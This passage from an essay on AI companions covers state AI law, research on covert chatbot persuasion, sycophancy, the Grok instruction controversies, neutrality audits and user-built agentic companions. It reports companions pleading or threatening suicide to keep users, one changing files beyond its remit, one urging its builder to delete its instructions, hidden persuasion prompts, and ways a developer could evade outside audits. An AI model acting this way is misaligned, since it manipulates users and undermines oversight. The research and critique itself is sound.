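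President Trump's December 2025 order discouraged state AI laws but could not repeal them, and by June states were increasingly legislating anyway (ABC News, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, 2026). Attempts to override state laws then moved to Congress. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from early June. Days later, the White House offered to support federal child-safety and age-verification laws in return for blocking state AI laws (Stan, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that combined a duty of care for AI companies with an override of state laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

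A small developer can't easily follow a dozen different state rules on memory, and a teenager shouldn't lose her protection when she crosses a state line. Both are reasons for a single national law, but nobody yet knows which rules work. Differences between the states could help researchers find out. From July 2027, a general chatbot will be allowed to remember a 15-year-old's troubles in California if a parent agrees, but not in New York. Researchers could compare what happens to the two groups if companies have to share the data and Congress hasn't already imposed the same rule on both states.

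## Judging the effects on democratic debate

New York's ban on personal opinions will stop a chatbot from telling a 15-year-old which party to support, but it doesn't cover adults, who can vote. Someone who talks to a companion every evening will sometimes bring up rent, immigration or an election, and the developer can influence its replies. This makes companions part of digital democracy, in which people form political opinions, debate and participate in politics through digital systems.

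A companion could affect a user's politics in three ways:

- *Persuasion.* She trusts it, and it argues for a view she doesn't hold.
- *Reinforcement.* It agrees with the views she already holds, and she becomes surer of them.
- *Lost contact.* Time with it replaces conversations with people who disagree with her.

Researchers have studied persuasion in large experiments, reinforcement mostly in short ones, and lost contact hardly at all.

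### Eight weeks of covert argument

Most experiments on AI persuasion pay people to discuss a political subject with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. They measure how persuasive such a conversation is, but not how often one would happen in ordinary use. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested both.

The researchers built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants spent four weeks getting used to it, with tasks such as planning trips. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to groups for eight weeks. For 1,422 people, they gave the chatbot hidden instructions to argue against the person's existing view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone without conditions. The chatbot was told to do this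 in a sentence or two, at most once per conversation, and only when a subject such as jobs or taxes gave it a natural opening. The other 1,738 used the chatbot without these instructions, and 632 of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about UBI as part of the final survey.

The covert arguments often failed to reach participants. After five weeks, only a third of the people in the covert group had seen the chatbot mention UBI. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, which raised the share to 60% by the end. Even so, UBI came up in only 3.4% of the group's conversations.

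| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift towards the chatbot's side | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| The same shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Increase in feeling that the chatbot was trying to persuade | 0.13 SD | 1.55 SD |

The 95% interval for the covert effect runs from about zero to 0.069 SD. The average effect, 0.034 SD, includes the 40% of people who never encountered the subject. If the hidden instructions had no effect on them, the effect on each of the other 60% averaged 0.034 / 0.60, or about 0.057 SD. The researchers' estimate is higher, at 0.068 SD, because they counted only conversations in which the chatbot argued its assigned side. On either figure, people who received the covert argument moved less than a fifth as far as those who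 had the open conversation.

Rare exposure therefore explains only part of the difference. The covert arguments were also much shorter. The median conversation had 54 words in sentences naming UBI, compared with 212 in the open chat. People whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings received more than twice as many arguments as those whose conversations had offered the fewest, but they were no more persuaded.

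The comparison slightly overstates the advantage of open persuasion, because the researchers measured its effect minutes after the chat, while many of the covert arguments were weeks old when they measured theirs. They cancelled a later survey that would have shown how long each effect lasted. In an earlier test on the same platform, participants were paid to discuss social media with a chatbot that favoured it. Their views shifted by 0.168 SD, and 0.101 SD of that remained three weeks later. If the effect of the open conversation about UBI faded at the same rate, about 0.22 SD would remain, still more than six times the covert effect.

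### Why a companion might have more influence, or less

The participants used the chatbot as an assistant, and had done so for only a month when the covert arguments began. People give more weight to an opinion from someone they admire and want to please. A companion could exploit this by sounding disappointed, without offering any argument. The experiment provides little evidence about this kind of influence. The effect was larger among people who trusted the chatbot beforehand (0.060 SD compared with 0.021 SD), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

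A companion's memory of its user may also matter. In *Tailored to you* (2026), Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues found that people who used personalised chatbots for five days sought advice and shared information differently from those who used an ordinary one. If a man has told his companion that he is afraid of losing his flat, it could present a housing policy as the answer to that fear. But this might not persuade him, and he might notice that the companion keeps returning to the subject.

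The effect also depends on the subject. UBI came up relatively easily because 1.8% of conversations concerned economic problems, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion. Velez and colleagues expect weaker effects on polarised issues, where people have firmer views. Someone who talks to a companion mostly about her marriage might offer even fewer openings for economic policy, though perhaps more for arguments about divorce law or the roles of men and women. Effects could be stronger on obscure ballot measures, because a voter may have no opinion to defend.

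All the participants were registered voters, with an average age of 47, so the result isn't evidence about 16-year-olds who are forming political opinions for the first time. An experiment that secretly changed children's politics would be hard to justify. Researchers could instead study openly persuasive conversations on harmless subjects, with consent, and compare teenagers who are attached to a chatbot with those who aren't.

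The experiment may understate what a determined company could do, because the instructions were deliberately restrained and nobody had trained the model to be more persuasive. In other ways it overstates this, because the researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week and added prompts about economics. The result is good evidence against the fear that a few hidden sentences can quickly convert millions of people, but weak evidence about the effects of an intimate companion used for years.

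### When voters ask for advice

Covert argument matters less if users ask for political advice themselves, because the request already gives the AI a chance to influence them. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes voters who used AI during the US midterm elections of November 2026 to research their ballots and even to choose candidates.

Requests for voting advice seem to make up a very small share of use. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude in late September 2026. About 0.5% concerned elections or voting, and about one in 10,000 asked for a voting recommendation. Nearly 6% touched on politics and social issues, so a user is more likely to encounter a political slant in a conversation about housing or crime than after asking how to vote.

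When people do ask AI about elections, error may be a bigger problem than manipulation. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) reports on a review of 3,000 AI-generated voter guides in which leading chatbots got basic information wrong up to 48% of the time. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) adds that chatbots also recommended candidates. A voter who trusts her companion may not check a polling date with anyone else.

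LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) summarises experiments in which the arguments containing the most information persuaded people most, but the most persuasive arguments also tended to be the least accurate. A developer that trains a chatbot to persuade people might therefore unintentionally train it to misinform them.

### From opinions to actions

A companion could also affect politics by getting people to act on views they already hold. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, ran two experiments with 14,779 British adults. In conversations of about seven minutes, AI models tried to get them to add their name and email address to a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament. These conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment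 and 19.7 in the second, compared with a chat on a neutral subject.

The versions that changed opinions most did not gain the most signatures. In the second experiment, a strategy based on facts about the issue was among the best at changing opinions but the worst of eight at producing signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that combined all the techniques. Signing increased mainly among people who already supported the cause, while opinions changed mainly among those who didn't.

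This matters for companions because agreeing with users is what they do most readily. A companion that says "You're right, and you should do something about it" might mobilise a sympathiser without changing her views, and an experiment like the one on UBI would record no effect. Democracies need people to sign petitions, so mobilisation isn't bad in itself, but it is objectionable when a developer encourages supporters of one cause and stays silent with supporters of another.

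The participants were paid to talk, and a signature takes little effort. It is uncertain whether a chatbot could get people to vote, canvass or break the law. Hackenburg and colleagues think the main obstacle to influencing behaviour this way is getting people to have the conversation. A companion's regular users already talk to it, so that obstacle does not apply to them.

### Whether warnings protect people

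Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a short warning that chatbots can be prompted to persuade or manipulate and may present information selectively. The study involved 3,208 Americans. Without the warning, conversations with the chatbot shifted people's answers by an average of 8.4 points on a 100-point scale. The warning reduced the shift by 48%, which would leave a little over 4 points. In one of the two experiments, also telling some people which side the chatbot would argue made no detectable further difference.

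The warning did not significantly reduce general trust in AI, which suggests that people became wary of the argument rather than of chatbots altogether. Suspicion can still lead people to reject good information. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), DiGiuseppe and Robison told some people that ChatGPT was biased towards the party they opposed, which made the chatbot 28% less effective at correcting their beliefs.

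*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about social issues with a biased AI assistant. Their views moved towards the assistant's, and most didn't notice the bias. Warning them before or after they wrote made no difference. The warnings may have failed because the assistant offered to complete people's sentences, which made its opinions part of their own writing. In a conversation, people can more easily see which words are the chatbot's.

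A companion can argue with a user about a strike and also help her write to her brother about it. A warning might protect her in the argument but not while the companion drafts the letter. The warning would probably also lose force with repetition, because a companion's user would see it for months, whereas each experiment tested people only once. Developers should still warn users when a political discussion begins, but a warning doesn't excuse a slant that the developer could have removed.

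### Agreement that hardens opinions

Cheng and colleagues found that flattery makes people surer that they are right in personal quarrels, and something similar happens in politics. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues ran three experiments on four political topics with 3,285 people. Brief conversations with agreeable chatbots made people more extreme in their opinions and more certain of them, while chatbots that challenged them had the opposite effect. People preferred the agreeable chatbots and saw them as unbiased, but saw the challenging ones as highly biased.

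One-sided facts caused the change in opinions, while validation made the conversations enjoyable. A developer could therefore keep some validation and still provide facts from both sides. If a user is angry about a tax rise, a companion can acknowledge that the higher tax bill will hurt and also explain what the tax pays for.

Ordinary chatbots adapt to users' politics even when nobody instructs them to flatter. For *AI Pandering* (2026), Bisbee, Clinton, Larson and Lee had AI models play users with various political outlooks. These simulated users talked to ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety without stating their ideology. The chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations. They recommended different news sources to different users and expressed different degrees of confidence in the same facts. They sometimes encouraged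 users to act on their views, which is worrying given the petition experiments.

John Burn-Murdoch of the *Financial Times* reached a more hopeful conclusion in March 2026. According to the extract in beSpacific's *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, he found that the main chatbots steer people with extreme views towards the centre, even when they have information about the person's politics. Grok led people towards the centre-right, and ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek towards the centre-left. UnHerd (2026) published a sharp attack on his methods.

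A chatbot can pander to users and still moderate their views. Suppose it would normally take a position of 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, but argues for 65 when talking to a user at 90. It has pandered, because it would have told other users something different, but it may still pull this user towards the centre. Arguing for 65 instead of 50 with a user at 60, however, would push that user further from the centre. Moderation on average could therefore hide a shift towards more extreme views among people who started near the middle.

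Disagreement doesn't always help either. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), which had 336 participants, moderate and open-minded people seemed easier to persuade, but some people with more extreme views became more entrenched when the chatbot disagreed. This finding is exploratory and comes from reading the conversations, but it is a reason not to have companions argue with everyone. Asking what evidence would change the user's mind is less likely to start an argument.

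The short-term effect of one-sided agreement is well supported, but none of these studies followed people for months with a companion they were attached to, so whether the effect accumulates into lasting polarisation is conjecture. Short-term responses may not persist, since the appeal of warm chatbots changed considerably over four weeks, at least in personal matters.

### Fewer conversations with people who disagree

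The worry about lost contact depends on the claims that chatbots reduce the time users spend with other people and that some of the lost conversations would have exposed users to different political views. The experiment by Zhao and colleagues gives some causal evidence for the first claim, but none of the research on displacement measured the second.

Many people may well rarely hear opposing political views from their friends, because friends often share each other's politics. Suppose a retired man has ten political conversations a month, eight with friends who agree with him and two with a neighbour who doesn't. If a companion replaces half of them at random, he loses one conversation with the neighbour on average, but if he gives up the unpleasant ones first, he loses both. That outcome is more worrying and seems quite likely, because the companion's main attraction over the neighbour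 is that it doesn't annoy him.

Even a chatbot that argued with him couldn't replace his arguments with the neighbour. She has to live with the result of the election too, and arguing with her may teach him why a decent person would vote the other way. A chatbot can explain the same position accurately, but it doesn't pay rent or vote. People also learn to run a meeting or accept a defeat by doing these things together, which they can't practise with a companion.

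Researchers could test the claim fairly easily. They could take chatbots away from some participants for two weeks and ask everyone in the study to list each political conversation they had, whom it was with and whether they disagreed. If the people without chatbots have no more conversations across political lines than the others, the loss of human contact to chatbots is a reason to worry about loneliness but not about democracy.

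### Who controls what the chatbot says

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when users of the social network X asked about baseball, video games and the renaming of a streaming service. Newsday (2025) reports that when the computer scientist Jen Golbeck posted a photograph from a dog show and asked whether it was true, Grok replied with a discussion of attacks on white farmers. Musk had often expressed similar views. xAI said that an employee had broken company policy by making an "unauthorized modification" to the chatbot's instructions, and it corrected the problem.

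Without the company's approval, one person had changed what a widely used chatbot told people all over the world. The change was easy to notice because it was clumsy and many of the answers were public. Companion conversations are private, so if a companion told each lonely user that newcomers were to blame, but only when immigration came up, users could not compare the replies they received with anyone else's.

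A company that runs a popular chatbot could give every user different political arguments, and neither its opponents nor the press would know what to rebut. By contrast, opponents can see a political advertisement and answer it, and a newspaper's readers all get the same articles, though the paper may be biased. The objection to chatbots applies even if covert persuasion has little effect, because it concerns who has the power and whether anyone can check its use.

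A small effect could also decide a close vote. Suppose ten million people vote in a referendum, two million of them use the same chatbot, and covert arguments move 1% of those users from No to Yes, as the UBI estimate suggests. Those 20,000 switched votes would change the margin by 40,000, or 0.4% of the total. But the estimate's interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7 percentage points, so the true effect might be zero.

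Companies have a commercial reason to limit bias in their chatbots. In the UBI experiment, the covert group found the chatbot slightly more biased and was 0.11 SD less willing to keep using it, but the group's use didn't fall measurably during the eight weeks. Someone attached to a companion would probably tolerate more bias, since leaving would mean losing the companion.

Governments can also put pressure on developers. In July 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that barred federal agencies from buying AI systems that sacrifice accuracy to "ideological agendas" and named diversity initiatives as a threat (Fortune, 2025). A government may reasonably want accurate software for its own offices, but developers may not want to maintain a separate chatbot for the state, so the government's definition of neutrality could spread to private conversations. China's draft rules on AI companions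 are more direct because they cover content.

### The case that language agents could improve debate

The same ability to persuade can correct false beliefs. Velez and colleagues cite nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. A chatbot can also answer dozens of questions about vaccines, which few relatives have the patience to do.

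AI companions might also reduce hostility between political parties. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), Americans had short conversations with a chatbot that appeared to support either their own party or the other one, and that either agreed or disagreed with them on an issue. When the chatbot defied expectations, for example by supporting the other party but agreeing with them, people disliked the other party less and thought the two sides were closer together. However, the chatbot had to invent a partisan identity. An honest companion could try to get the same effect by describing real voters who don't fit the stereotype, though the experiment didn't test this.

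Supporters of *language agents*, AI systems that carry out tasks as well as converse, hope they will help more people take part in democratic debate. Most people lack the time to follow a planning dispute or coordinate with others who share their interests. If a tenant wants to stop her landlord from closing a playground, an agent could find the date of the council meeting, explain both sides' arguments, put her in touch with other tenants who want to object, and help her prepare a two-minute speech. It might also filter her news to serve her purposes instead of a platform's advertising, and warn her when another chatbot seems to be manipulating her.

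AI agents that help people take part in public decisions would do most for those who can't afford a lawyer or a lobbyist. But an agent that filters the news can also hide every opinion its user dislikes, and one that writes objections in seconds can flood a council with letters nobody has read. It would also be a mistake for tenants to send agents to a meeting in their place. Part of the value of self-government is that people hear each other and can see how they reached a decision, and the losers would have little reason to accept a result negotiated between opaque programs.

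So far, experiments support only the hope that short conversations can correct beliefs and soften hostility. The rest is a design proposal, which could be judged partly by whether tenants who use such an agent attend more meetings and know more about the other side's case. Companion developers also have a reason to build the agent badly, because users who attend council meetings have less time to talk to it.

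### Neutrality by default

People use a companion for company or help, and they haven't agreed to hear its owner's politics. Using the companion to win votes for a party would breach Lange's duty of good faith. A companion should therefore be politically neutral unless the user asks for something else. An adult may choose a socialist character to argue with, because she knows what she is choosing.

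Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) defines neutrality as treating opposing viewpoints with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis, a definition others could use. A tester can ask a chatbot for the best case for rent control and the best case against it, then compare the answers. This standard applies to opinions, not facts, so a chatbot shouldn't tell half its users that a false claim is true.

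The Grok episode shows a gap in this definition. Grok's reply about the dog show looked balanced because it described the genocide claim as "highly controversial" and attributed arguments to "some", but the slant lay mainly in raising the subject at all. A test of neutrality therefore has to cover what a companion brings up unprompted as well as how it answers political questions.

The test should also cover each subject separately. A chatbot that leans far left on housing and far right on policing would seem neutral on average. Testers should not rely on users' ratings, since people in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues mistook agreement for neutrality. Even accurate answers can be slanted. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a study in which accurate AI summaries of history, written in response to neutral questions,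 subtly shifted readers' opinions.

No definition of political neutrality will satisfy everyone, because people disagree about which questions are matters of fact. This is a reason for developers to publish their definition and test results, and for legislators to leave the definition out of the law. A government that could fine companies for political bias would have the kind of influence over private conversations that neutrality is meant to prevent.

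### Publishing the instructions

A hidden instruction to argue for a policy would clearly breach the duty of candour. The developer should publish the political instructions it gives the companion, with a dated record of every change. It can do this without publishing users' private persona settings.

After the genocide episode, xAI began publishing Grok's instructions, which allowed reporters to test their effects. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes how the newspaper's reporters put 41 political questions to Grok under successive sets of past instructions. By 11 July 2025, the changes had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions, mainly those about government and the economy. A version for businesses, without these instructions, gave much more neutral answers, which is good evidence that the instructions caused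 the difference.

But publishing a chatbot's instructions may not reveal a bias that comes from training. In the same month, people noticed that Grok 4 searched for Musk's posts before it answered questions on subjects such as abortion and immigration. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that its official instructions didn't tell it to. Reading the published instructions would therefore not have revealed the problem. The programmer Simon Willison thought the model had probably inferred from Musk's ownership of xAI that it should consult his opinions. The company then added an instruction telling Grok not to rely on Musk's stated beliefs.

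Few users will read the published instructions. They are mainly useful to journalists and researchers, who can use them to connect a change in the chatbot's answers with a decision by the company. Publication serves this purpose only if outsiders can confirm that the published text is the one in use.

### Auditing from outside

A chatbot's slant has to appear in what it writes, so people outside the company can look for it. If a chatbot raised UBI in 3.4% of ordinary conversations, as in the field experiment, an auditor who held 100 similar conversations would have a 97% chance of seeing at least one mention (1 − 0.966¹⁰⁰). If it raised a subject in only one conversation in 1,000, the auditor would need about 3,000 conversations for a 95% chance. That many would take a person a long time, but a program that simulates users could hold them easily.

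One mention proves little, since any chatbot may bring up UBI in a conversation about unemployment. The auditor has to compare how often the chatbot mentions UBI with the rate for an earlier version or another company's chatbot. The field experiment also suggests how a developer could evade detection. Its chatbot argued for UBI with some people and against it with others, so an average over all the conversations might have shown no slant. An auditor using a new account could also miss the slant, because the chatbot would have no history to adapt to.

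Auditors therefore need simulated users with different politics and months of stored conversation, as well as volunteers willing to donate their real conversations. The developer should not be able to recognise the test accounts. Testing this way protects privacy better than letting an auditor search everyone's conversations, and it makes covert persuasion risky for a company, especially close to an election. Audits should be frequent near elections and follow every change to the political instructions, because Grok's replies about genocide appeared and stopped within days.

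### Giving users a say

Even when a companion is neutral, open and audited, its owner still decides what counts as neutral. Users have to live with that decision, and Lange's argument about the power to rewrite a companion implies that they have grounds for complaint if nobody is accountable to them for it. Giving users a say in governance would partly address that complaint.

xAI promised in May 2025 that the public could review and comment on every change to Grok's instructions. What happened next shows how little an invitation to comment guarantees. In June a user complained that Grok was too progressive because it had said right-wing violence tended to be deadlier. Musk agreed and promised a fix, and by 6 July Grok had instructions to give "politically incorrect" answers. One user had been heard, apparently because the owner already shared the opinion.

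A better arrangement would be a panel of users chosen at random, with members from across the political range. The developer would show the panel proposed changes to political instructions, answer its objections in public and wait a fixed time before going ahead. The panel would need the power to delay a change, except in an emergency such as the one in May. If its objections have not delayed or altered any change the company wanted after several years, users probably have no real say.

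Users shouldn't make the final decision, however. Most of a chatbot's users might support the same party and vote for a companion that favours it, which would be unfair to other users and to non-users who live under the same government. A panel's decisions should therefore be subject to the same audits as the developer's.

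## What users, parents and teachers should do

Users decide what to tell a companion, how to treat it and when to stop using it. Parents and teachers can help younger users with these decisions. What can fairly be asked of users depends on what they can see of the companion and how freely they can judge it.

### How much users can fairly be asked to do

A user sees only her own conversations, and not the training or the hidden instructions behind them.

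Attachment also weakens users' judgment about what to disclose and whether to leave. In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), almost all participants said they told a chatbot more when they perceived empathy, including sensitive details about grief, trauma and their dealings with other people. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had begun romantic relationships with AI companions between the ages of 18 and 25. One woman had decided to delete her companion after an exam because she no longer needed it, but its farewell made her doubt the decision.

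CIPPIC's *Digital Companions, Real Consequences* (2025), an opinion piece from a Canadian law clinic, compares the shared duty to protect minors with car safety. Governments require seat belts, manufacturers install them, and parents and teachers show children how to use them. This division of labour is sensible, but the comparison is imperfect because some companions send messages pleading with users to stay, while cars do nothing to discourage seat belt use.

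It seems fair to expect adults to decide some things in advance, while they are calm, such as when to stop for the night and what never to share. Blaming them for giving in at midnight to a message that exploits their attachment is much less fair. A 16-year-old has less responsibility than an adult, and a lapse by any user does not excuse the developer.

### Keeping one's judgment and one's friends

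*We Need Accountability in Human-AI Agent Relationships* (2025) holds that users have duties to themselves. Its example is heavy drinking, which an AI agent might not comment on. Some philosophers doubt that anyone can owe a duty to herself, since she could release herself from it whenever she liked. Even without such a duty, a user who wants to keep her friends has reason to protect those friendships.

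Before acting on a chatbot's advice about a quarrel, a user can ask it to argue the other person's side, since flattering replies tend to leave that person out. She can tell at least one person about anything important that she tells the chatbot. She can also type instead of talking. A few participants in the study of perceived empathy did this because they found it easier to get absorbed in a voice conversation and disclose too much. When the subject is politics, she should remember that a chatbot can be set up to persuade. This advice is a reasonable inference from the research, but nobody has tested whether these habits prevent dependence.

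### Other people's secrets and a partner's trust

A girl whose friends have hurt her can tell a chatbot about it, because that is her own experience. But if one of them told her in confidence about having an eating disorder, she has no right to pass that on. The friend can't see where the information goes or ask for its deletion.

*Who are you?* (2026), a study of AI systems that imitate a person from their messages, warns that private conversations contain other people's secrets, such as a friend's sexual history. The researchers removed third parties' names, which helps protect privacy but makes the system worse at recalling useful information. They also suggest that messaging platforms notify the other person and let them refuse before an AI assistant reads a shared conversation. Until platforms do this, users should leave out names and confidences and ask before uploading a friend's messages.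 They shouldn't need permission just to mention a friend, since people don't ask for it before writing about a friend in a diary.

*The Fragility of AI Companionship* (2026) describes users who wondered whether it was ethical to have a romance with an AI and a human at the same time. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants had a boyfriend and a Character.AI companion that acted jealous. She started calling the boyfriend "my boy best friend" in the chat, and the companion responded a little better to that.

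She owed the companion no explanation. What she owes her boyfriend depends on what they expect of each other, and couples differ on whether a romance with software is a betrayal, a game or nothing much. He can't say what he thinks of it unless he knows about it, so she should tell him that the relationship exists and roughly what it involves, though she needn't show him the transcripts. If she is hiding it because she expects him to object, that is a good reason to tell him.

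### Whether users owe anything to the AI

*Digital Companionship* (2025) reports that some Replika users felt morally responsible for their companions, whether or not they believed the companions had humanlike abilities. One user asked, "What are my ethical obligations as a partner in the relationship?"

One argument for treating a companion decently doesn't require it to have feelings. Kant thought that people who are cruel to animals become hard towards other people. The philosopher Tobias Flattery, in *The Kant-Inspired Indirect Argument for Non-Sentient Robot Rights*, examines a version of this argument for robots. Applied to companions, it runs roughly as follows:

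1. People respond to a lifelike companion partly as they would to a person.
2. The way they get used to treating it therefore affects how they treat people.
3. Someone who torments a companion is more likely to become cruel to people.
4. So there is a moral reason not to torment it, even if it feels nothing.

The argument depends on whether habits carry over, which is a question of fact. The University of Melbourne's *Abusing a robot won't hurt it* gives the sceptics' reply that there is no conclusive evidence that violent films and games make people violent. A companion may be a worse influence than a film because the user writes the insults and gets an answer, but that is a guess. In *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (2025), people judging the abuse of a humanoid robot worried that the cruelty would spread to living beings, but when the robot was less lifelike, they argued about property and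 sentience. The study didn't test whether cruelty spreads.

Kate Darling has argued that letting people harm social robots could damage society's moral character, and that this is a reason to consider giving the robots rights. *Why Indirect Harms do not Support Social Robot Rights* disputes that argument. Even if harming robots does damage moral character, users would have a reason to behave better, but it wouldn't follow that the robots have rights.

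Some cruelty seems wrong regardless of its consequences. In *Virtue and Vice in our relationship with robots*, Sparrow, the critic of companions for older people, asks readers to imagine that a former partner makes a robot replica of them and sexually assaults it. This seems wrong even if the person copied never finds out. By the same reasoning, a pupil who models a companion on a classmate in order to humiliate it shows contempt for the classmate. The psychologist Sherry Turkle makes the milder point, in Scientific American's *Please Be Polite to ChatGPT*, that politeness to AI is a sign of respect for oneself.

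A separate reason not to torment a companion is that it might be able to suffer. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) points out that a user who wrongly believes her companion isn't conscious may make it suffer by abusing it. She gives up almost nothing by refraining, so even a small chance that it can suffer is reason enough. The same reasoning gives little support to more demanding duties, such as staying up to keep it company, because she would certainly lose sleep and nobody knows whether closing the app could harm even a conscious companion.

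A user's sense of obligation to a companion can be a product of its design, so the companion's pleas are not enough to show that the user owes it anything. In Chen and Hiniker's study, one man told his companion he was tired of studying. It replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved, and he began to ask about its worries. A woman kept swearing that she loved hers, because it kept asking. When another wanted to leave a companion based on a character from a book, it threatened to kill itself.

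De Freitas calls this "caregiving-system capture". A companion's signs of distress trigger the motive to protect someone vulnerable, so a user who leaves feels that she is abandoning someone in need as well as losing a source of comfort. He predicts that the resulting guilt helps explain why some users see less of other people, but researchers have not yet tested this prediction.

A language model can produce pleas to stay without feeling anything, so a user's guilt is very weak evidence that her companion needs her. Knox and colleagues therefore ask developers to monitor what moral status users give their companions and how this harms the users. On present evidence, a user has some reason not to be cruel to a companion, but its begging gives her no reason to stay. If it threatens suicide, she can close the app without replying.

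### Users who build their own companions

Some users now control much of what a developer normally would. They connect a language model to a memory, a timer and tools such as email so that it can act while they are away. Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026), in *A Life of Its Own*, call these systems *agentic AI companions*. They inspected the code of 12 open-source projects without running it, and interviewed ten women who had built or modified companions. Nine described their companions as romantic partners, and six had never programmed before.

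The timer, or "heartbeat", runs the model even when the user has sent nothing. In a companion called pulse, the model can then explore, create something, contact the user or rest. Even if the model rests, the software saves a short note about the interval and gives it to the model at later heartbeats. The companion may later mention what it "did" while the user was away. Unlike an ordinary chatbot, it did run during that time, but this is not evidence that it missed the user.

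AI systems that give similar replies can have important differences in their code. The assistant GAIA stores facts only from what the user said, while the companion Miru also stores the model's impressions of the user, which may be wrong. Miru's code checks whether the user has recently been active before it delivers a message. Another companion, dylan-heartbeat, sends whatever the model writes unless the model produces a specific marker that means "do nothing".

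The builders knew all this and still saw their companions as independent. One woman had mentioned in passing a school she regretted not attending. She was moved when her companion searched the school's website after a scheduled wake-up. She said that "waking him up was programmed", but that he had decided what to do next. This is further evidence that reminding people they are talking to AI does little to change how they relate to it.

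If duties follow control, many of the developer's duties pass to the builder, but not all.

| What someone has to control | Who controls it | What that person should do |
|---|---|---|
| Notes about the user | The builder | Read and correct them; keep the model's guesses apart from her own statements |
| Unprompted messages | The builder | Put quiet hours and refusals in code, since a model may ignore a written instruction |
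| Spending, posts and emails | The builder | Require confirmation; tell recipients that an AI is writing |
| Defaults in the shared code | Whoever publishes the code | Make silence the default; state which limits the code enforces |
| The model's habits and replacement | The company that supplies the model | Disclose known faults and announce changes |
| Response to a crisis | Often nobody | The builder should ask a friend to check on her |

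Someone who builds a companion only for herself can't be disloyal to her user the way a company can, so her duties of care become a matter of prudence. But she has strict duties to other people. One participant let her companion email pen pals, who were real people, without reading the letters herself. Another participant's companion disclosed her occupation in a forum post. A builder who gives a friend access to her companion becomes that friend's developer and owes him everything a company would.

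Feng and colleagues suggest that builders needn't read a companion's diary but should always be able to inspect and correct its records about them and any of its actions that affect the outside world. In practice, builders tended to set limits late. One woman gave her companion read-only access to files after it had already changed some and broken its own messaging connection. Another deleted much of her companion's instructions at its "strong suggestion". Builders should set permissions before the first conversation and change them only after a day's thought, away from the chat. The interviews came from one social media platform and the researchers didn't verify what participants told them, so the findings can't show how common such problems are.

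### Signs of dependence and a trial period without the chatbot

The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *AI Companions*, official guidance for parents, lists these warning signs: withdrawal from friends and family, loss of interest in hobbies, mood changes, falling grades and a preference for AI over people. Spark & Stitch Institute's *AI Companions Are Talking to Kids* adds distress when separated from the chatbot and reliance on it alone for talking through problems.

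These lists of signs are expert opinion, and most of the signs also fit depression or bullying. Questionnaires don't yet solve this problem. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, a review, found at least seven, each supported by only a few studies. One scale in use has eight items and no clinical cut-off, according to *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students*. Asking what the chatbot has replaced and whether the user can stop is therefore more useful than looking for a score.

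An adult can find out by stopping for two weeks:

1. For a week beforehand, she notes her bedtime, whom she sees and how lonely she feels out of ten.
2. She tells one person about the plan and arranges something for the hour when she usually chats.
3. She turns off notifications and skips the farewell conversation, which might draw her back.
4. She compares her notes at the end, and again two weeks later.

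In the abstention experiment by Zhao and colleagues, the gap in time spent socialising widened over the fortnight, so a weekend's break is probably too short. However, the participants were adults who used AI mostly for practical tasks. Nobody has tested such a break on teenagers or on people attached to a companion.

Some people shouldn't give up an AI companion without help. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* warns that losing an AI support can cause grief and, in rare cases such as delusional attachment, more extreme danger. During an outage, one teenager asked on Reddit how to hold back thoughts of suicide without the chatbot. Anyone who relies on a chatbot this way needs professional help in place before cutting down, and should cut down gradually.

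### Starting a conversation without driving use into secrecy

Parents often miss that teenagers use AI companions for emotional support. *What Parents Can See* (Berkane, Bischops and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,489 Reddit posts from teenagers' forums with 139 from parents' forums. Teenagers mentioned emotional support more than any other benefit, in 27% of their posts, while parents mentioned it in 5% of theirs. Parents raised sexual or age-inappropriate content in 47% of their posts, and teenagers in 6%.

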